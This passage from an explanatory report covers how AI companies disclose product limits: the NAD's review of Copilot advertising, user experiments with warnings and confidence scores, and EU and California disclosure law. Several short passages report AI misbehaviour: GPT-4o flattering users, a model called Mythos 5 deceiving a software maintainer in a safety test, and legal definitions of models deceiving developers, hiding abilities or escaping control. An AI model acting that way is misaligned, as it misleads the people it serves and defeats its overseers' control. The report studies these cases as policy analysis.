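| Copilot works "seamlessly across all your data", and its Business Chat feature works "in the flow of work" | Business Chat cannot create a document in another Microsoft app without manual steps | Disclose material limits clearly and conspicuously |
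| The share of users who report higher productivity grows from 67% after six weeks to 70% after ten and 75% later | The study measured how productive people felt | Drop the claim or disclose what it is based on |

The NAD treated the two undisclosed limits differently because it judged only one of them to be material. It thought the claims about files implied that Copilot had no significant limits on their type, size, length or number, but it decided that the actual limits made no difference to how consumers used the product. That may be true for most offices but not for one that works with very long contracts, so a decision that is fair for the typical customer can still leave others unpleasantly surprised by a limit that affects their work.

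Business Chat was a more serious case, partly because Microsoft used the name "Copilot" for both the chat feature and the assistant in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and other apps. A customer who had seen Copilot produce slides in PowerPoint could reasonably expect Business Chat to do the same. The NAD concluded that consumers would not necessarily understand the difference, and asked Microsoft to disclose the limit in its advertising. A technical document would not have solved the problem, because a buyer who reads "seamlessly" has no reason to look for manual steps.

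The productivity figures came from a real survey of whether users felt more productive, but a buyer would want to know whether they were. Someone can feel more productive while spending just as long on a report, especially if checking the AI's draft takes up the time saved. The rise from 67% to 75% is also weaker evidence than it looks if people who found Copilot unhelpful had stopped using it by the later weeks. The NAD did not review certain other productivity claims because Microsoft permanently dropped them during the inquiry.

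Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations to clarify its claims. The case led to clearer advertising about what Copilot can do, but not about how often its output is correct. The NAD accepted that Copilot can summarise a file, but its published account of the decision includes no figure for how many of those summaries contain a mistake.

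## Does disclosing limitations change how far users trust a product?

A company can accurately disclose a limitation to the right people without changing their behaviour. Researchers have tested warnings, expressions of doubt, confidence scores and short cards on thousands of people, mostly in online experiments with questions whose answers the researchers knew. The effects are generally small, and some of the messages that people like best have the least effect.

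### Trust and reliance

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. An office worker may distrust a chatbot but still paste its answer into a report because the deadline is an hour away. A colleague who trusts the chatbot may still check the answer because a mistake would be serious.

People's reports of their own reliance can also be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an experiment with medical questions, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, depending on the group. According to the logs, they opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

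Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting a product's output when it is right. Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with how reliable the product is on the task at hand. A user with calibrated trust might accept a chatbot's summary of a famous novel but check what it says about a new tax rule.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 are right. The table shows three imaginary users. One sees no warning, one sees a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes", and one sees a specific warning that helps them recognise doubtful answers.

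| Warning | Right answers the user accepts | Wrong answers the user accepts | Cases of overreliance | Cases of underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% of 80 | 90% of 20 | 18 | 8 |
| General | 75% of 80 | 75% of 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Specific | 90% of 80 | 40% of 20 | 8 | 8 |

The general warning prevents three cases of overreliance but causes 12 of underreliance. It is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a drug dose but probably not for a film recommendation.

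The figure is four because the chatbot gives four right answers for every wrong one. A warning that makes users equally wary of every answer becomes harder to justify as the product improves. At 95% accuracy, it is justified only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and at 99% accuracy, 99 times as much. This is the best argument for the decline in medical disclaimers, although wrong medical answers can easily be that harmful.

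The calculation assumes that a wary user discards the answer. If the user checks a correct answer instead, they lose only the time spent checking, so a warning that leads people to check does much less harm than one that leads them to discard answers.

In this example, the specific warning improves calibration, unlike the general one. One way to measure calibration is to subtract the share of wrong answers that people accept from the share of right answers they accept. The difference is zero for the first two users and 50 percentage points for the third.

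### Do people notice the warnings?

The clearest evidence on whether people notice disclosures in chatbots comes from studies of other subjects. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 60 people used a chatbot that put ads in its replies, with a disclosure modelled on the one in Google's sponsored search results. Four people clicked the disclosure, 27 noticed it without clicking, and 29 didn't notice it. People may notice a disclaimer about mistakes even less, since it looks the same in every conversation.

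People remember a disclosure better if they see it before the conversation starts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two disclosures shown at that point. Afterwards, 98% of one group remembered a label saying that they would talk to an AI, and 79% of another remembered a statement that the chatbot intended to persuade them. But 29.5% of the people who saw no label also reported remembering one, so recall figures overstate how many people read a label, especially a familiar one.

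*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study by a school student in California, has a similar problem. Todkar asked 52 people to read short paragraphs of advice and rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.40 when the disclaimer was in bold type and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Since a missing disclaimer can't influence anyone, the ratings probably don't measure real influence well. The differences in ratings between disclaimer positions on the page were not statistically significant.

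Even people who read a warning may learn nothing new from it. In the persuasion experiment, 98% of those who saw no label still knew they had talked to a chatbot. General warnings about mistakes have the same weakness. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking its output said they did so at least some of the time.

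Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, also asked respondents to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample statements. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to suggestions that they check the results and send feedback. This can help someone word a short disclaimer, but the researchers did not test whether the preferred wording leads to more checking.

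### Does a fixed disclaimer change what people do?

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, provide the most direct test of a fixed disclaimer. They asked 400 people in the United States to answer difficult logic questions from the LSAT (the US law school admission test) and to count the chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had chosen the advice so that it was wrong about as often as it was right.

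One group saw a disclaimer under every piece of advice. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and included a note that the AI might not know the full context. A control group saw the same advice without the disclaimer.

The analysis covers only cases where the AI's advice differed from the participant's first answer, because only then did participants have to decide whether to follow it. On the LSAT questions, people without the disclaimer switched to the AI's answer 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With the disclaimer, these figures were 71% and 44%. The disclaimer seems to have reduced both underreliance and overreliance, a better result than the general warning produces in the worked example.

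The combined measure of appropriate reliance improved significantly (p = 0.04), but this result needs some caution because it was one of 36 comparisons in the study. Chance alone would produce one or two results that strong. The LSAT part also used only two questions. The share of correct final answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

The disclaimer had less effect when participants estimated the number of jellybeans in a photograph. Bo and colleagues measured how far each participant moved from their first guess towards the AI's number. If a move of more than half the distance counts as reliance, reliance on bad advice fell from 61% to 53% with the disclaimer and reliance on good advice fell from 80% to 74%, but neither change was significant. People may find it easier to follow "verify this" when they have an argument to reread than when they are estimating jellybeans,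 since they can do little to check that number.

Each person saw the disclaimer only four times, whereas someone who uses Copilot every working day may see its disclaimer thousands of times a year. Bo and colleagues suspect that the effect of the disclaimer they tested would fade as users got used to it, and suggest that such warnings work best for new or occasional users.

### Are specific warnings better?

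The specific warning in the worked example assumes that users can recognise the answers it applies to. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when they can't, or don't want to. In this experiment, people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political issues, both on their own and with AI help. Readers thought writers held more extreme opinions when they had used AI. When asked, most writers said they would not want this.

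The researchers then recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up warning such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". These writers had to acknowledge it before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between that paragraph and their own. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred them to their own in 57.8% of cases. None of the warnings changed either figure significantly.

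These warnings were specific, appeared at the right moment and were hard to miss, so poor visibility can't explain the result. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably isn't why people prefer AI text. The writers may have thought that a clearer paragraph was worth some exaggeration. They may also have found nothing extreme in the paragraph and decided that the warning didn't apply. The warning described a tendency across many paragraphs and didn't identify any sentence that needed changing.

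By contrast, the statement about persuasive intent in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made the chatbot less persuasive. One difference is that people who know someone is trying to persuade them can discount everything that person says without finding a particular fault. Another is that the writers wanted the AI's paragraph, whereas few people want a chatbot to manipulate them.

Neither experiment compares "AI can make mistakes" with a warning about a particular weakness, such as outdated voting deadlines. Users can tell at once whether the voting warning applies to their question, which they can't do with the warning about political tone. The voting warning should therefore work better, but this is an inference from experiments on other subjects.

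### When the answer itself expresses doubt

A chatbot can also express doubt about an individual answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* tested two ways of doing this in September 2023 with 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could look up anything they liked. Most saw answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. Half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" in one group, and with an impersonal phrase such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" in another.

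| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "There is uncertainty" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

The first-person wording improved people's overall accuracy by almost nine percentage points. Nearly all the gain came on questions the AI got wrong, and people did not become less accurate on those it got right. The impersonal wording moved the results in the same direction, but its effect on overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

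This result is surprisingly good, because the researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrase "I'm not sure" did not indicate whether a particular answer was wrong. It may have worked by making people more careful in general. Participants also reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt in the first person, compared with 23% of the others.

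But the people with no AI did slightly better than any other group. An AI that is wrong half the time gives poor advice, and the expressions of doubt prevented most of the resulting harm but not all of it. A current chatbot would be right more often on many questions, so access to it would be more useful and unnecessary doubt would do more harm.

People who saw "I'm not sure" rated the system as about equally trustworthy but were less willing to use it. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt and 3.36 for those who saw the impersonal wording. A company that chose its wording by asking users what they liked would therefore pick the impersonal version, which was less effective. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the disclaimer or one of the other two designs also rated the advice as less helpful.

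### Showing where the doubt is

Later researchers tried to show users which part of an answer was doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions from the same collection, again with four right and four wrong AI answers. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and another saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

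More detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no scores, and the increase held for both right and wrong answers. Those who saw the diagram agreed about as often as those who saw no scores but checked less. They clicked links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

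People seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarised all the key information. The scores were also unreliable because the researchers generated them with ordinary current methods, which tend to produce overconfident scores even when the answer is wrong.

Differences in set-up help explain why this experiment's results differ from those of *I'm Not Sure, But…*. The questions came from the same source, but Villavicencio and colleagues put a Google search panel beside the answer. People who saw no scores already checked a lot, so a warning could improve their behaviour less. People also have to interpret a red bar, whereas they hear "I'm not sure" every day. The groups were about half the size of those in the earlier study, which makes a moderate improvement easier to miss.

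Evidence is more useful to users when they can inspect it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is a kind of accidental disclosure that appears where the problem is. Sources are less dependable. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites work in which citations increased trust even though they gave the claim little support.

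### Confidence and accuracy figures

People disagree about what a numerical confidence score means, even though it looks more precise than a warning. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence of 85% as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

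The team then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults in June 2025. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong. For example, the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Depending on their group, people also saw a label of high or low confidence, a figure of 85% or 30%, a list of sources, or nothing extra.

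On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. They rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 and those marked low confidence 3.62. The confidence indicator thus affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither had much effect. Participants could not look anything up, and most people presumably don't know the dose of a blood pressure drug.

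People who saw percentages trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw the words "high" or "low", by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust depended overwhelmingly on that, and the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference.

A confidence score of 85% describes one answer, whereas an error rate that a company publishes in advance, such as 15 wrong answers per 100 questions about medicines, describes the product. None of these experiments gave people a measured error rate before they used a chatbot, but the interviews suggest that the company would need to explain plainly what it had counted. Confidence scores also have to be accurate. Participants found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, while one said that high confidence in a wrong answer might make him stop using AI.

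### Comparing the designs

Three of the experiments report how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates can be calculated for each design, as in the worked example. A larger gap means better calibration. The LSAT rows include two more designs from Bo and colleagues. One highlighted uncertain words in red or pink, and the other gave the reasoning but left people to work out which answer it supported. Because of rounding, some gaps are a point off the difference between the figures beside them.

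| Experiment | Design | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I’m Not Sure, But…*, medical | No doubt | 89% | 67% | 22 |
| | "I'm not sure" | 90% | 52% | 38 |
| | "There is uncertainty" | 89% | 60% | 29 |
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT | No disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| | Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| | Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |
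| Villavicencio and colleagues, medical | No scores | 83% | 52% | 31 |
| | One score | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| | Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 30 |
| | Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 31 |

The best design in each of the first two experiments was a plain sentence that added about 16 or 17 points. No design comes near the 50-point gap of the hypothetical specific warning. The rows are comparable only within an experiment, because the LSAT figures leave out cases where the person already agreed with the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that any of their displays changed the gap, so the drop from 31 to 22 points may be due to chance.

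The experiments probably make some designs look more useful than they would be in a real product, because the AI in all three was right only about half the time. At the LSAT acceptance rates, if a user at first disagrees with 100 answers and half of them are right, highlighting cuts overreliance from 28 cases to 19 but raises underreliance from 17 to 24, so the total falls from 45 to 43. If 80 of the answers are right, overreliance falls from 11 to 8 but underreliance rises from 27 to 38, so the total rises from 38 to 46. The disclaimer would reduce the total in both cases. These figures are only illustrations, because the effect of highlighting on right answers was not statistically significant and people might behave differently with a more accurate AI.

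Incentives also differed. Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28 and a bonus of up to 26 cents for correct answers, and made them answer alone first, which encourages people to think. Warren and colleagues' participants only had to give their opinion of a screenshot. Many real users get no bonus, haven't come up with their own answer, and want to finish quickly, so they may rely on the AI more than these participants did.

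However, nobody in these experiments risked their own health. A person asking about their own medicine has far more reason to check the answer than someone answering eight questions for pay. The type of medical information matters too. Warren and colleagues found that people trusted the chatbot less on the drug dose than on plants or physics, but Todkar's respondents trusted medical paragraphs the most. Todkar's paragraphs gave general wellness information without specific advice, and such information is easier to believe than an exact dose from a chatbot.

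### Are short cards easier to use?

Most users never open a model card or system card, and those who do may struggle with its length. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, designed a short card that lists an AI system's risks, benefits, safeguards, data and accuracy, with contact details for complaints. They compared it with a longer report on the same subject in a study of 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public.

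Each participant read a card about one system and a report about another, and wrote an email for or against the system after reading each document. Members of the public, for example, wrote to the organisation that had installed it. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Email grade with the report | Email grade with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card |
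|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

These differences are much larger than those in the experiments on warnings. With the card, members of the public scored a full grade higher and finished about a minute sooner, and 70% of them preferred it. The grading may have favoured the card somewhat, because emails earned credit for mentioning risks and safeguards, which the card listed side by side. Some participants, including experts, missed having the detail of the full report.

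The two systems were an imaginary supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. A chatbot has many more uses, so its card would have to leave out more. The task tested whether people could use the information in an argument, not whether they would rely on the system less when it was likely to be wrong.

A shorter model card might reduce the trust that users say they have in a product. Bogucka and colleagues describe earlier research by Bracamonte and colleagues in which people without technical training found short model cards easier to understand than long ones but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy. People may take length as a sign of thoroughness, so a company could gain trust by publishing a longer card that readers understand less well. A short card with a link to the full report would serve both readers who want a summary and readers who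 want detail. Bogucka and colleagues also cite evidence that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%", and a card for the public could easily use the first format.

### Does admitting a fault cost a company trust?

Schilke and Reimann found in 2025 that people trust others less when they admit to having used AI, which suggests that honesty can reduce trust even when the admission is voluntary. The finding is much weaker evidence about how users respond when a company discloses a product's limitations. People who use Copilot already know that it is AI, so they learn nothing about who did the work from a warning about its mistakes. The warning can also help them decide which answers to check, whereas a colleague's admission that an email came from a chatbot doesn't identify any error in it.

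Lower trust can also be a good result. If people believe a chatbot is right 95% of the time but the true figure is 80%, a disclosure that lowers their estimate brings it closer to the truth. Users then make fewer mistakes, though the company may lose some business.

Some people take a warning as a sign of good character. One of Todkar's respondents said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees read a low confidence score as the company's way of saying "we want to let you at least know we're trying". These are individual comments, but they point to a real risk that users will check a product less if a disclaimer makes the company look honest.

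A company also has to decide whether to admit a fault before somebody else finds it. The closest evidence in these experiments is how trust changed after Warren and colleagues revealed the correct answers. Across right and wrong answers combined, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Expressing doubt early therefore seems to have made the drop slightly smaller. But people who saw high confidence also tended to think better of the chatbot at first, so they had more trust to lose. The test also concerned single answers from an unnamed chatbot, and a company's reputation may respond quite differently.

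Evidence about real AI companies is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery only after users had noticed it, and Willison was still delighted with the company's detailed second account. This suggests that a thorough late admission can restore some trust, at least among experts who read such posts. The case can't show whether OpenAI would have kept more trust by warning users on the day of the update.

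Whether a company protects its reputation by admitting a fault depends on how likely the fault is to come out anyway. Suppose a company would lose 10 points of public trust by admitting the fault and 30 if someone else exposed it. It loses no trust by staying silent in the meantime, because many buyers are not suspicious of silence. The company then does better to admit the fault if the chance of exposure is above one in three. None of these experiments measured either loss for an AI product. Still, millions of users can see a chatbot's flattery within days, while a fault that shows up only in a company's own test records may stay hidden for months, so a company concerned about its reputation has much less reason to disclose the second kind.

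## Does disclosure help a company comply with the law, or expose it?

The law gives companies reasons both to disclose a limitation and to keep quiet about it. Some laws require developers to publish documents or hand them to regulators. Others penalise companies that exaggerate what a product can do or fail to warn about its dangers, and in those cases either side may quote the company's documents.

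The table lists the main disclosure duties under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 as of early December 2026. The maximum EU fine is whichever of the two figures is higher.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation of a general-purpose model, with test results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
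| EU: information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build on the model | As above | As above |
| EU: notice that a chatbot is an AI | Users | 2 August 2026 | As above |
| EU: instructions for a high-risk system | Organisations that use the system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | As above |
| California: safety framework | The public | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
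| California: transparency report on a new frontier model | The public | January 2026 | As above |
| California: report of a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | As above |

### What the EU requires

The dates for the AI Act come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025, according to the law firm Kennedys in *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

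The current text of *Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, entitles each audience to a different amount of information. The AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can ask for a model's test results. Developers must give companies that build on the model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The public gets only a summary of the training material. A developer could therefore comply while keeping a failure rate in documents that customers don't see. Free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

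Even the companies that build on a model may not get its test results. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum information they must receive, such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy and release date. The list doesn't include error rates, so a company that wants them has to argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without them.

An insurer that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model may want to know how often the model misreads a policy document. If the developer has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, it must usually answer within 14 days, provided that the insurer needs the information to understand the relevant limitations, though the developer can still protect its trade secrets. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also requires signatories to keep old versions of their documentation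 for ten years. It only encourages them to consider publishing any of that documentation, so the insurer's customers may never learn the answer.

Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't prove that it does. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency rules. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025), but it must still obey the Act.

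Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking these rules or for giving it incomplete or misleading information when it asks. It must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine. The text does not specify whether keeping a commitment lowers the fine or breaking one raises it.

The Act's strongest rule on limitations applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the accuracy the developer found in testing, the measure it used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. Instructions like these would fill most of the gaps in Microsoft's Copilot note, but a general chatbot doesn't usually count as high-risk. Even when the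 rule does apply, as with the hiring software, the developer must give the instructions to the employer but not to the applicants.

In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the rule for hiring software by 16 months from its planned start in August 2026. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. Developers can reasonably ask for a standard before they have to publish an accuracy figure, because figures measured in different ways are hard to compare. Until the rule applies, employers have to negotiate for the information themselves.

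Ordinary users get a much simpler disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to ensure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says this will help people "calibrate their trust in the content". That seems optimistic, since nearly everyone in the persuasion experiment recognised the chatbot without a label. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI complies with this rule even if it gives the wrong voting deadline.

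Developers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. That duty began only on 2 December for systems already on the market in August. The marks can help someone trace where a picture came from but do not show whether it is accurate. The European Union's *Article 99* sets the fines for breaking either rule. The European Union's *Chapter XII* sets a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for a company that answers a national authority's questions with misleading information.

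### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and can include the report in a system card. A smaller developer has to give only its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

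Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what safeguards they apply. Each company chooses its own thresholds but must then comply with its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

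California lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies check what the companies claim. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach". It is partly meant to collect evidence for later laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report lists the level of detail in companies' safety frameworks among the decisions that will shape how well the approach works.

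SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators added this exemption late in the process, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The section that sets the penalty applies only to large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section.

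One reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because a company that says nothing can't break it. The exemption for good faith weakens this objection, and large developers can't stay completely silent because they have to publish their assessments. But it still partly holds for interviews and blog posts. These are voluntary, so a cautious lawyer might well advise an executive to say less in them.

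Under SB 53, a developer can redact its required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what sort of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This helps with NTIA's problem of telling withheld information from unknowns. The rule covers only those documents, but if Microsoft's Copilot note followed it, readers would learn whether Microsoft had removed a figure for accents.

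The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition requires actual harm, except when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In UK AISI's July test, Mythos 5 deceived a stranger who maintained a software project, and investigators found no real-world harm. That episode was among the most alarming failures of the year, but it probably falls outside the definition.

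For a very large company, California's penalties are small next to the EU's. A developer with $500 million in revenue could pay at most 0.2% of it for one violation in California, and about 3% under the AI Act. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU maximum rises to $300 million, while California's remains $1 million per violation. California's penalty may still matter because a finding that a company misled the public could damage its reputation and help people who sue it for other reasons.

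New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said at the signing that developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for repeat violations.

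### Everyday failures and frontier law

These state laws would do little for someone whom a chatbot has misled about a medicine. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people the wrong dose of a drug and 100 of them become seriously ill. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Even if a court treated all 100 illnesses as one incident, the definition also requires the model to have done one of three things:

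- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A wrong dose is none of these, so the developer would not have to assess the risk under SB 53, put it in the transparency report or report the illnesses to the state. The AI Act's rules for the most advanced models are somewhat broader. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks they cover. But these rules also concern large-scale harm.

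Legislators had a reason to limit the law this way. A single release could in principle cause a catastrophe before anyone had time to sue, whereas courts and consumer agencies already deal with misleading products. SB 53 expressly leaves people's other legal remedies in place, so someone who took the wrong dose would have to rely on older laws against deceptive advertising, careless advice and defective products.

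This division also affects what companies write. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish its assessment of biological weapons risk, but not how often its chatbot gets a drug dose wrong. System cards had begun to emphasize severe risks before the law, but the law gives companies another reason to continue.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: a promise becomes a legal standard

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI classifies dangerous abilities. That rating meant the model might be good enough at programming to help cause significant damage, especially if someone automated its use.

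The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating also obliged OpenAI to follow the part of its framework that requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

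OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, and described itself as "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

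If the Midas Project's reading is correct, the group needs to show only that the model was rated "high" and that the safeguards were missing, so OpenAI's own rating establishes most of the case against the company. On OpenAI's reading, the dispute depends on how autonomous the model was. To assess this, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, and it has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

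Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear, and objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Updating it would have been the safest course for the company. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, so OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy in January. Instead, it explained the wording in the safety report for the model it was releasing, which made the explanation look like an excuse, even if it was accurate.

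The good-faith exemption may help OpenAI less than it seems. It covers statements, so it could protect OpenAI's public claim that it complied. But SB 53 separately penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, with no such exemption. Under that provision, OpenAI would need to persuade a court that its reading was right, not just reasonable, although a court might give a company some latitude over ambiguous wording.

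SB 53 doesn't specify which safeguards a model with strong hacking skills needs. OpenAI set that requirement in its own framework when the framework was still voluntary, and California then made it binding. A company that had promised less would have faced no allegation, so the law may encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considers the requirement very undemanding because a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary. The law requires little of a company that writes its framework carefully, but companies that made detailed promises early are the most exposed.

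The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling, fine or settlement appears to have followed, so the alleged violation remains unproven.

### When a company overstates accuracy

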